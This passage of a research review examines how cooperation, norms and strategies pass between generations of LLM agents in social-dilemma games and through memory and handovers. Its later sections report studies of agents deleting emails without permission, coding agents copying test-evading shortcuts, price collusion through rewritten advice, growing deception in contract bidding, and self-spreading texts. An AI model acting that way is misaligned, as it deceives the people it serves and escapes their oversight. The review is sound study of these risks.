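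### Were the populations moving towards their priors?

Perhaps each population drifted towards the behaviour its model already favoured. Each newcomer would shift the inherited strategies slightly towards its model's prior, and after ten generations little of the starting strategies would remain. This would explain why GPT-4o's runs all moved in the same direction, and why newcomers differed from survivors in the direction of their model's trend.

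Models seem to bring different leanings to these games. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write complete strategies for a repeated social dilemma and found that each model had its own biases, which affected whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) finds that models also differ in the rules they use to judge donors, with Claude 3.5 Haiku applying fairly stable standards and GPT-4o varying more in its judgments.

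If the models' priors drove the trends, populations of the same model should approach the same long-run pattern whatever strategies they start with, even when survivors are chosen at random. They should approach it faster when newcomers read one strategy instead of six, because newcomers then have less information to learn from. Nobody has published these tests for the donor game.

The strongest evidence against the idea is that the populations changed at all. First-generation agents wrote their strategies without seeing anyone else's, so those strategies were already samples from the model's prior, meaning what it does before it has any evidence. In Griffiths and Kalish's theory, a chain of samplers that starts at the prior stays there. Individual runs may vary, but the average over many runs should stay the same. GPT-4o's five declines don't fit this prediction well.

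Claude's average wealth can rise even if its average generosity doesn't, because wealth grows so steeply with generosity. Five populations that all give 50% end with 394 units per agent. If they drift apart until they give 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%, they still give 50% on average, but their average wealth rises to about 1,390 units. Some of Claude's apparent progress may therefore come from runs spreading out in both directions. Working out how much would require first- and last-generation donations for all the runs.

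A defender of the prior account has two replies. First, learners who choose the most likely strategy instead of sampling can exaggerate a slight leaning, so a population could move beyond its starting point. Second, the first agents invented a strategy while newcomers modified other agents' advice, and a model may be more generous when revising a strategy than when inventing one. The second reply is plausible, but it changes the claim. The population would then be approaching an attractor of the rewriting prompt, in the sense Perez and colleagues used for the telephone game, and one could not predict the endpoint by asking a single agent what it would do.

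In Claude's runs, a population's outcome may depend on whether it starts above a threshold. If so, the starting point has a lasting effect, which a chain that converges to its prior should not show. The threshold therefore conflicts with the simplest explanation based on priors, unless ten generations were too few for the effect of the starting point to fade. The evidence for the threshold is too weak for this to count heavily against priors.

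The convergence proof also assumes one teacher per learner, but each newcomer in the donor game had six. According to *Bias and population structure in the actuation of sound change* (2015), a mathematical study of how pronunciation spreads, a population with one teacher per learner keeps a level of variety that reflects the prior, however many examples each learner hears. That variety disappears when learners have two or more teachers and hear many examples.

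Interaction can reverse the preference an agent has on its own. In simulations by Flint and colleagues, a lone Llama agent preferred one word of a pair, but groups of six or more settled on the other. For the pair "her" and "his", GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his" while Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. The outcome depended on how each model reacts to its recent history, not just on its first choice.

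GPT-4o does not lean towards defection in every setting either. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network, and cooperation lasted for all 100 generations. Populations with Hindi prompts drifted towards defection, while those with English prompts kept a balance of strategies. Agents in this game could repay the same neighbours directly, which makes cooperation easier than in the donor game. Still, if GPT-4o has a prior about cooperation, it depends on the game and the wording of the prompt.

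A prior may not be necessary to explain GPT-4o's decline in the donor game. Its early strategies punished cheats so little that stingy agents could score higher than generous ones, and copying the highest-scoring agents would then have lowered donations even if newcomers copied perfectly. Claude's successful runs are harder to explain, since something had to counter the advantage of giving less. Either the strategies made generosity advantageous, as the late ones did in theory, or newcomers kept adding generosity that selection failed to remove. A set of Claude runs with random survivors, half starting at 10% and half at 90%, would show which of these mattered more and whether the two halves converge.

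## Do the findings hold for newer models and other games?

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 donor-game experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether newer Claude models would still become more generous over the generations and newer OpenAI models less generous. Pilgrim and colleagues had a 2026 model rewrite prompts from one generation to the next, but their agents solved arithmetic problems instead of playing the donor game.

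Most other recent studies let agents choose among strategies that a model wrote once, before the first generation. Agents can switch strategies, but no strategy changes as it passes from one agent to another. In terms of Price's equation, change comes only from selection and a little random mutation. These studies can show which strategies win, but not whether newcomers would make those strategies more or less generous.

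### Two players who keep meeting

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. When the same two players meet for many rounds, each can respond directly to the other's past choices, so they don't need the public records of the donor game.

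Willis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for the repeated game. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

1. The model writes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language and turns each into computer code.
2. The 75 strategies play one another for 1,000 rounds per match. In some conditions there is noise, meaning that each move has a 10% chance of coming out as its opposite.
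3. Twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes, go through a Moran process until all of them share one attitude. An agent draws a random strategy of its type for every match.

Zúñiga Bolívar tested four models with three kinds of prompt, making 12 combinations, and ran each condition 500 times. One prompt described the game plainly, another disguised it as something else, such as a trade negotiation, and the third had the model criticise and rewrite the strategies it had written from the plain prompt.

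If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would be proportional to its starting share. The design therefore has a neutral baseline, which the donor-game experiment lacked.

| Aggressive agents at the start | Noise | Aggressive takeovers expected by luck alone | Aggressive takeovers observed, lowest to highest combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 12 | No | 33% | 2% to 27% |
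| 4 of 12 | Yes | 33% | 14% to 40% |
| 8 of 12 | No | 67% | 12% to 65% |
| 8 of 12 | Yes | 67% | 52% to 77% |

From an equal start without noise, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations and neutral ones in the other two. In four of those ten, however, the lead over neutral strategies was only one or two percentage points, within the margin of error. With plain prompts, neutral strategies cooperated with one another at least 88% of the time, so a neutral takeover was nearly as good as a cooperative one. There is stronger evidence that aggressive strategies did worse than luck alone would predict.

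With an aggressive majority and noise, aggression won more than half of the runs in every combination. Most of this came from its head start, as only three combinations went above 67% (Zúñiga Bolívar counts two, but the paper's table has a third at 70%). Noise seems to have removed the cooperators' advantage more than it gave aggressors one. A strategy that answers defection with defection works well until someone defects by accident, and then two players who both meant to cooperate can keep retaliating against each other.

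The prompt that asked models to rewrite their strategies gives limited evidence of transmission bias. Before the rewrite, Claude's cooperative strategies cooperated 56 percentage points more often than its aggressive ones. Afterwards the gap was 16 points. Two of Claude's aggressive strategies playing each other earned 1.0 points per round before the rewrite and 2.4 after it. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the same figure went from 1.02 to 1.07. Claude's aggressive strategies seem to have earned more mainly because they had become less aggressive, although Zúñiga Bolívar takes the higher payoffs as a sign that rewriting makes aggression more capable. Each model rewrote its own strategies only once, with no newcomers involved, so the results don't show what ten rounds of rewriting would do. Still, models evidently differ in how they change a strategy when they revise it, which is one possible explanation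 for the divergence in the donor game.

### Chinese developers' models

In both of these studies, each model turned its own plans into code, so its strategies depended on its coding ability as well as its plans. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) instead had GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for every model. The study covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1.

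In runs with an equal start and plain prompts, aggression took over 1% of the time for Qwen, 2% for Kimi, 8% for GLM and 9% for DeepSeek. These four Chinese models averaged 5%, the same as the four Western models, so the developer mattered more than the country.

Cooperative strategies led in only 6 of 12 combinations. But when a DeepSeek model redid the code for about a tenth of the strategies, the count rose to 9. Every switch was between cooperative and neutral, which is another reason not to put much weight on such counts. (The paper also gives 9 of 12 as the Western figure, where the earlier one has 10.)

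Noise changed the ranking of the developers. Qwen went from 1% aggressive takeovers to 44%, the highest of the four, while Kimi rose only to 28%. Zúñiga Bolívar describes Qwen and Kimi as the pair that resists aggression, but with plain prompts this is true of Qwen only when no agent makes mistakes.

### Large anonymous groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* reports a much gloomier result. It simulates 512 users whose assistants run on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user gives the assistant either selfish or collective instructions. For each combination of model, instruction type and game, the researchers had the model write 512 strategies in advance.

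Assistants play 20 rounds in random groups of 4 or 64, and all they learn about the others is how many cooperated in the previous round. Users then compare payoffs under the Fermi rule and sometimes copy a better-paid user's model and instructions. There are three games:

- **Public goods:** contributions double, and the whole group shares the result equally.
- **Collective risk:** everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes.
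- **Shared resource:** a stock grows back unless players take too much.

In the table, 0% welfare is the worst total that a group could earn and 100% is the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
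| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Part of the difference comes from the payoffs in the public goods game. A player who contributes 1 unit in a group of 4 gets back 2/4, or 0.5, and so loses 0.5. In a group of 64, the player gets back 2/64, or about 0.03, and loses about 0.97. The loss nearly doubles, though the contribution benefits the group as much as before.

Large random groups are also much alike, which weakens competition between groups. If half of all users give collective instructions, a random group of 4 has a 31% chance that at least three quarters of its members are collective users. For a group of 64, the chance is about 1 in 26,000. Small groups of mostly cooperative players do form and do well, and other users can copy them, but large groups with such a mix almost never form.

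Anonymity makes cooperation even harder to sustain. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can stop cooperating with the one partner who cheated. But a player who knows only that 40 of 63 others cooperated doesn't know whom to punish and can only stop contributing, which also hurts the 40 who cooperated.

The collapse happened without fierce competition. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1 and the strength of selection was 1, so even with the largest possible payoff gap, a user had only a 73% chance of copying someone with a higher payoff. The simulations ran for a long time, though, and the researchers present the results as showing the direction in which imitation pushes a population, not how fast a real one would change. Other selection strengths changed the numbers, but larger groups were still riskier.

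### More agents at the table, or more tables

Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population can help cooperation. They varied the number of agents who copy one another but kept the number who play together at six, so their finding need not contradict the earlier result.

Researchers had five models play a game in which six agents pay into a pool to avert a disaster, and measured what each model earned when grouped with each of the others. From these payoffs they calculated which model would spread by imitation. If the whole population plays in one group, whoever pays least earns most, whether or not the group succeeds. In that case, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to stop paying in the last round. With a 90% risk of disaster, the models that selection favoured reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random.

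With 30 agents at randomly mixed tables, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always contributed exactly its fair share, at risks of 50% and 90%. The switch to Gemini came at only seven or eight agents. Once agents can compare themselves with those at other tables, a free rider whose own table fails no longer looks successful. At a risk of 10%, Qwen won in both cases, but reaching the target at that risk isn't worth the contributions required.

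Vallinder and Hughes ranked 12 agents against one another within a single population, which is closer to the one-table case. By this reasoning, Claude's growing generosity is more surprising, and something in the donor game must have offset the effect of this ranking. The public record is the obvious candidate, since a stingy agent could lose future donations.

Flint and colleagues also found that chance affects results more in small populations. The repeated prisoner's dilemma studies had only 12 agents per population, so they needed hundreds of runs per condition.

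### When models mix

Cooperation among copies of the same model can be more fragile than it looks. In Huynh's game, groups of six Gemini agents reached the target every time, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents paid exactly enough to reach the target, so a single missing payment in the last round made the group fall short. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents paid slightly more than they had to and could still reach the target with a Qwen agent in the group.

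A generous newcomer can have the opposite effect. One Grok 4.20 agent, which contributed far more than its share, rescued five Qwen agents in most games. But generosity also led to free riding. GPT-5.6 Luna normally contributed about 20 of its 40 units, but only 10.5 when it played with five Grok agents. Vallinder guessed that the GPT-4o agents in his mixed donor-game population first took advantage of the generous ones, which is at least consistent with how some newer models behave.

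*CoopEval* mixes models more systematically, pitting Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash against one another in four social dilemmas, under several arrangements that should make cooperation worthwhile. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points, then calculated what would happen if users kept moving to the models that earned more. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everybody defects and 100% is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

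| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection among models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, one meeting | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, detailed public record | 23% | Not calculated |
| New partners, simple public record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Same partner, repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

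Selection made outcomes slightly worse where defection was advantageous and much better where the arrangement made cooperation advantageous, as one would expect from Price's equation. This means that selection does not always favour selfish agents among language models.

For the donor game, the two weak results with public records are the most worrying. The detailed record included what a partner's earlier partners had done, which agents need to know for justified punishment, but payoffs were if anything lower than with the simple record, though the margins of error overlap. Agents also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, which is the reverse of what a working norm of indirect reciprocity would produce.

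However, these agents had no predecessors to learn from, and a sequence of meetings lasted only five rounds on average. In the 2024 experiment, Claude's populations had ten generations to develop their strategies. The newer models clearly don't start with a good norm for judging strangers, but nobody has tested whether they could develop one and pass it on to later generations.

### Norms that agents write and vote on

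Written norms did better than imitation in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Its agents fish from a shared stock without knowing exactly how their payoffs work. They can punish one another, see how well others did, and vote each round on a norm one of them proposes. A run ends when the stock collapses, an agent starves, or 50 rounds have passed.

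The researchers tested which parts of this system mattered by removing them in runs with three of their seven models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Populations that could neither vote nor see how well others did lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Seeing others' success alone raised this only to 17.6, while voting alone raised it to 27.1. Populations with both lasted about 23 rounds (implied by the average of 21.0 over all four versions). Adding imitation to voting thus seems to have shortened survival, perhaps because the agents who look most successful in the short run are the ones overfishing.

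Voting helped some models more than others. With voting alone, GPT-4o's populations lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models' populations lasted 32.3. Survival is an imperfect measure of cooperation here, because agents that fish too little starve. When fish were plentiful, populations of smaller models often lasted longer if they started out selfish.

The agents reworded their norm from round to round, so the text could drift or improve. But the same agents remained throughout, so they never had to explain the norm to a newcomer.

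*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* studies generations of GPT-4o agents whose strategies, written as prompts, spread by copying and mutation. It compares prompts in English, French and Hindi, and the French ones gave the most volatile populations. It also varies which agents meet. Cooperation was highest in networks where a few agents have many neighbours and most have few. It fluctuated widely when every agent was connected to every other, or when all connections ran through one agent. In those two kinds of network, cooperation was also no longer associated with higher earnings. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models, but the effect of the network probably doesn't depend on the model alone.

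### What each study can say about inheritance

| Study | What spreads | Does anyone rewrite it between generations? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategies | Yes, every newcomer |
| Willis and colleagues and both studies by Zúñiga Bolívar | An attitude, with strategies from a fixed pool | No |
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | A choice of model and instructions | No |
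| Huynh and colleagues | A choice of model | No |
| *CoopEval* | A choice of model | No |
| *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* | A norm that wins a vote | Reworded each round, but by the same agents |
| *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* | Strategy prompts | Prompts mutate as they spread |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | Yes, but the task isn't a social dilemma |

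Mutation could mean that a model rewrites a prompt or that an agent switches to another one, and only a rewrite would reveal the model's own bias. The newer work therefore provides a good deal of evidence about selection but very little about transmission. If Claude's newcomers in 2024 were making inherited strategies more generous, most of these designs couldn't have detected the same effect in a newer Claude.

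Pilgrim's experiment suggests that a rerun should also record which founder each agent descends from. When the researchers charged agents for each token, all 20 surviving agents descended from a single founder in eight of ten runs. That never happened when survivors were chosen at random. A cooperative population's behavior could likewise come from one lucky opening strategy, and an average over agents wouldn't reveal it.

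### Do the models keep their ranking?

The ranking of models by how much they cooperate changes considerably from one game to another. GPT-4o was the least generous of three models in the donor game. In the 2025 experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, its cooperative strategies took over in 53% of runs with plain prompts, slightly more than the 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When models met only once in *CoopEval*, GPT-4o was the only one that still cooperated about half the time in most games, while the newer models nearly always defected.

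Zúñiga Bolívar found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of the four Western models tested, and suggests that OpenAI's models have changed since the donor-game experiment. But GPT-4o had done just as well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with plain prompts, so the difference between the games is at least as good an explanation for the reversal.

The same model, GPT-5.4 Mini, did the most damage in large anonymous groups. By the end, 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game were running it with selfish instructions. In the prisoner's dilemma, its aggressive strategies cooperate less than 3% of the time. Partners who can retaliate soon stop cooperating with such a strategy, so it earns less than half as much as a cooperative one. In a group of 64, nobody can single out a selfish player, so the same behavior is profitable. A model that closely follows both selfish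 and cooperative instructions can therefore look very cooperative or very dangerous, depending on the game.

Google's models don't behave consistently either. With plain prompts and an equal start, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 14% aggressive takeovers and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2%. With the disguised prompt, Flash was more aggressive than Pro. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite kept welfare high in the public goods game even when every user was selfish. But in the shared-resource game with groups of 64, it reached only half of the possible welfare when every user was collective.

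Successive models from one developer can behave alike under some conditions and differently under others. When populations started evenly split and prompts were plain, aggression took over in 4% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When most agents started out aggressive, aggression took over less often with the newer model if there was no noise (12% of runs, compared with 36%) but more often if there was noise (60%, compared with 41%). A test under one set of conditions is thus a poor guide to whether an upgrade will preserve a population's cooperation.

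There is also too little evidence to say that newer models are generally less cooperative. Zúñiga Bolívar cites the 512-user study as finding that newer models worsen outcomes, but the May 2026 version of that study compares three models of similar age and does not make that claim. *CoopEval* does find that its newer models cooperate less when nothing rewards cooperation, though GPT-4o is its only model from 2024.

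### How these models compare with the strongest ones

Most of the models in these studies are small and cheap, because simulating a population takes thousands of queries. The 512-user study also kept reasoning effort low to save money. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are larger, but also well behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked first and second in November 2026. None of the studies includes those top two models.

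A stronger model might work out more reliably when cooperating is in its interest. *CoopEval* gives some support for this, since its more capable models mostly benefited from contracts and mediators and usually gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating. Cooperation among such models might then depend less on built-in generosity and more on whether the norm actually punishes cheats. But a model may not act on what it works out. Three of Huynh's five models mostly answered correctly when asked which of two strategies would earn more, yet paid about the same amount whatever the risk.

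Results for cheap models will still be relevant, because a large population of agents may well run on such models rather than on the best available. Huynh and colleagues chose theirs as the kind that developers would plausibly use to run many agents at once.

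## What is inherited when successors receive written strategies?

Vallinder and Hughes's newcomers inherited sentences, while other agents inherit a system prompt (as in the arithmetic market that Pilgrim and colleagues built), a memory file, a shared record of colleagues' work or a page of advice. In each case, the newcomer's weights stay the same and only its input changes. The people who run the agents can therefore read, correct or delete what one generation leaves to the next, or give it to a different model. All of this is much harder with trained weights. But a text affects behavior only through the model that reads it, so two models may act quite differently on the same text.

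Suppose an agent in the donor game has written down this strategy: "Start by giving 60%. Give nothing to anyone who refused a generous player. Do not think less of anyone who refused a cheat." A handover might then go like this:

1. The agent shortens its notes to fit the space available. The third sentence looks like a detail, so the agent cuts it.
2. A successor reads the rest alongside its own instructions, which may tell it to earn as much as possible.
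3. The successor interprets what it has read. It has to decide, for example, whether a player who gave 40% was generous.
4. After some games, the successor writes its own version for the next agent.

If a written strategy doesn't distinguish punishing a cheat from cheating, later agents may treat someone who punished a cheat as a cheat, which is the flaw that makes image scoring unstable. The norm can change in this way even if every agent means to follow it.

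### What rewriting loses

The best measurements of the first step come from software for long tasks. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, which engineers call compaction. The same agent usually continues the work afterward, but the results probably apply to handovers too, since successors in Liu's worlds lost nothing if they received the full records.

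Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, added standing instructions to conversations of about 100,000 tokens. A typical one told the agent not to delete emails until the user confirmed. A single summary kept 17% of these instructions on average, but GPT-5.4 mini kept anywhere from 7% to 98%, depending on its prompt and the kind of conversation.

Summaries tend to keep what an agent needs to finish its task and, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), are more likely to omit constraints on how to do it. Cooperative norms are mostly constraints of this kind, so they are at risk of being lost. For example, a summary of "Earn as much as you can, but help players in good standing" is more likely to omit the instruction to help.

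The losses add up over repeated summaries. In Zahn and Chana (2026), *Facts as First-Class Objects*, a model summarised a conversation containing 20 project decisions, then summarised that summary, and then summarised the result. The share of decisions still intact fell from 91% after the first summary to 62% after the second and 46% after the third. One decision was to retry a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three. When a summary lost such a decision, the model confidently used the usual value.

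This apparent drift towards a prior may come from how the researchers chose the decisions. All of them departed from common practice, so a model that forgot one and fell back on common practice would always seem to drift that way. The test was also small, and Zahn and Chana were promoting their own way of storing facts.

Agents that rewrite their whole memory at every step can lose information even faster. *AMBER* (2026) followed web-browsing agents after a site had rejected one of their actions. Their memory still included the rejection two steps later in 26% of runs, and five steps later in less than 1%. Agents that could only add to their memory made better use of such feedback.

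In Liu's chains of 300-character notes with GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that one note stated correctly was also correct in the next note 89% of the time. A missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time. If one ignores errors, the arithmetic from the two-norm example gives a long-run share of facts stated correctly of 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11) = 56%. The actual share levelled off at about 50%.

Missing facts could reappear because every agent played the game and might rediscover a rule for itself. Agents may not be able to rediscover a norm that works so well that nobody breaks it. Without rediscovery, a statement with an 89% chance of surviving each handover has a 44% chance of surviving seven. Better instructions to the writer are unlikely to help much. When Liu asked writers to revise the old note instead of writing a new one, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed and ruled out, scores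 barely changed.

The statements that survive can also change in meaning. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) finds that repeatedly rewritten memories increasingly misstate whether an event was planned, uncertain or real. Giving a model a distorted memory instead of a correct one raised its failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example, not a measurement, of another kind of drift, in which a user's mild preference becomes a strong one.

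A rewrite may also keep a claim but lose its source, which *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls authority collapse. An agent can then give a stranger's remark the same weight as an instruction from the user. In a population that relies on reputations, "A says that B refused to help" could become "B refused to help", and later agents would punish B without knowing that the claim came from A, a rival.

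### The same words, different readers

Wang and colleagues also tested what agents do after an instruction disappears. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before the software summarised the conversation. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. Their figures imply the following split:

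| | Sessions | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary kept the instruction | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Summary lost the instruction | 75 | 28 (37%) |

The instruction clearly mattered, but in 47 of the 75 sessions without it, the agent still deleted nothing. Its training may have made it cautious, or the rest of the summary may have given it no reason to delete anything. Someone who saw only those 47 sessions would have wrongly concluded that the instruction had survived. An observer could easily make the same mistake about a cooperative norm if the model already tends to cooperate.

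Even an accurate record can have different effects on different readers. In Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, 100 agents moved around a two-dimensional space and played the prisoner's dilemma with nearby agents. They cooperated 90% of the time with no record of earlier games, 26% with a record of the latest game against each neighbour, and 8% with a record of the latest three.

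The written reasons given by the Gemini 2.0 Flash agents suggest that they interpreted the past more negatively as the record grew longer. But this collapse happened among agents assigned varied personalities, while those without assigned personalities mostly kept cooperating. Claude's populations in the donor game, by contrast, did better with a longer record. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now old, so the percentages matter less than the fact that more information about the past can either increase or reduce cooperation.

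Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that came with a request to pass them on. They used chains of agents that met in pairs, exchanged messages and kept only their files between meetings. As agents restated an idea in their own words, it usually became more acceptable to them and blended with the default instructions already in their files. In one chain, a claim that agents owe their existence to American civilisation ended as a remark about the hardware and operating system they ran on.

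In some chains, the text kept spreading just as well after most of its original content was lost. Counting the agents that carry a norm's name or slogan could therefore greatly overstate how many still hold the norm. The ideas that survived intact were mostly those that agents copied word for word.

How often agents passed on the text also depended on where they had saved it. Agents that had saved it in the file that the software loads into their system prompt passed it on in 55% of attempts. Agents that had saved it elsewhere did so in 17% of attempts, mainly because they never brought it up.

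Some models rejected the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused it even when the researchers had put it into the model's own instruction file. It removed the text and warned the other agent. More capable models did not always resist. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet also refused harmless requests to replicate text, apparently because it distrusts any text that includes such a request. So a cooperative norm might spread less well among such models if it came with an order to pass it on.

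### How a bad norm spreads through a shared record

A shared record can spread rule-breaking among agents whose instructions forbid it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 coding agents. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test, so a correct solution would always fail. The rules forbade getting around the test and required agents to report the problem if they couldn't finish. In most experiments, agents could also see what colleagues had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it.

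When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams, 94% of agents who saw a colleague's accepted shortcut broke the rule, compared with 4% of those whose records contained only legitimate work.

That last comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because agents were not randomly assigned to see a shortcut. Teammates worked on the same problem, so a team where one agent had already cheated was more likely to have a problem that tempts every copy of the model to cheat. Vaid avoided this in other experiments by planting the shortcuts. The table shows the share of agents that broke the rule.

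| Model | No accepted shortcut in the record | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large. Luna's high starting rate seems to come from a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When agents had that sentence but no shortcut to copy, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when they had neither the sentence nor a shortcut.

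Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted shortcut. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't establish that Anthropic's models are generally immune to copying them.

A shortcut labeled "accepted" conveys both parts of a norm, what to do and how others will judge it. Vaid separated the two by changing only the label. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced the share of agents copying the shortcut from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 shortcuts, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Approval evidently matters, but so does seeing a working method, which even a rejected example provides.

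Warnings from agents that followed the rule helped most when they came before a shortcut was marked as accepted. When the record carried no labels, a warning in the team's chat cut the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18. In a separate comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled shortcut, but 82% did so when the record marked the same shortcut as accepted. A note in the record itself made almost no difference. A second warning reduced cheating further. When a team's record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

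The shortcuts spread easily between agents that could see each other's work, but much less through a handover. Agents that had seen an accepted shortcut and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%, a gap small enough to be chance with 168 agents in each group. The limited handover that makes good norms hard to pass on also seems to have blocked most of a bad one here, although a longer note or a copy of the code might have passed on more of it.

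### Strategies rewritten to earn more

Written guidance can also help agents cooperate at other people's expense. In Tian (2026), *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, two agents sold competing products and could see each other's prices but could not talk. After each round of simulated markets, another model read the full records and rewrote a page of general advice that both sellers received. Tian forbade this model from using the page to pass secrets.

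Even without the advice, the sellers charged more than they would have under full competition. After three rewrites of the advice, their prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn if the two acted as a monopoly. Total profit hardly changed. The sellers also behaved this way in markets that the rewriting model had never seen. The improvement in coordination had a p-value of 0.03 and was one of several comparisons, so the evidence for it is only moderately strong. The advice was readable and included keeping a steady discount relative to the rival and avoiding equal prices, which would give an investigator something to look for.

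Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had agents rewrite their own instructions after competing for contracts. The agents knew their real abilities, and the client saw only what they said. Averaged over the six models, the results for agents that had received no instructions about deception were:

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
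| Turns that contained a false claim | 48% | 63% |
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |

The agents were therefore already deceptive before they rewrote their instructions, and became more deceptive afterward. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rivals can't displace once it is common. The experiment doesn't show this, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and no population passed them on. It also lacked a control in which agents rewrote their instructions without competing first.

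When Ying and colleagues steered the rewriting towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro still won every contract. Yet Gemini and Kimi K2 then made more than five false claims per session, by the researchers' own definition, compared with fewer than four when they could rewrite freely. The researchers treat the result as reduced deception because the false claims appeared in a smaller share of turns. But rewriting an agent's instructions to favour honesty evidently doesn't guarantee honest behaviour.

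### Protecting a text and getting rid of one

The simplest way to protect a written norm is to keep it out of the summary. Wang and colleagues had a program extract standing instructions, store them separately and attach them to each new summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived, and agents followed them in 93% to 96% of tests. Sending a norm to the whole group at once, as in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, also saves agents from passing it along one by one. However, exact copying also preserves bad rules, and a norm can't improve if nobody may reword it.

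A short warning can protect agents from a text that someone else wants them to adopt. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to agents' instructions, and the ideas they tested almost stopped spreading. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the other agent to remove the text from its file.

Deleting a text removes its effects only if no other file preserves them. *Layered Mutability* (2026) changed an agent's written description of itself and let the agent build up 50 memories. Restoring the old description but keeping the memories left about 98% of the change in the agent's output, measured by differences in wording. Clearing the memories as well restored the model's original input exactly. Because the model's weights had never changed, only random variation in its output could remain.

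## What is inherited when a model is trained on its predecessors?

Clearing an agent's files doesn't remove a habit that is stored in its weights. Developers often make new models partly out of old ones, so such habits can outlast the model that first had them. There are four main routes:

- Developers continue training the old weights. The new model starts with all the old habits and keeps whatever the further training leaves alone.
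- A "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. This is distillation, and the two models can have quite different weights.
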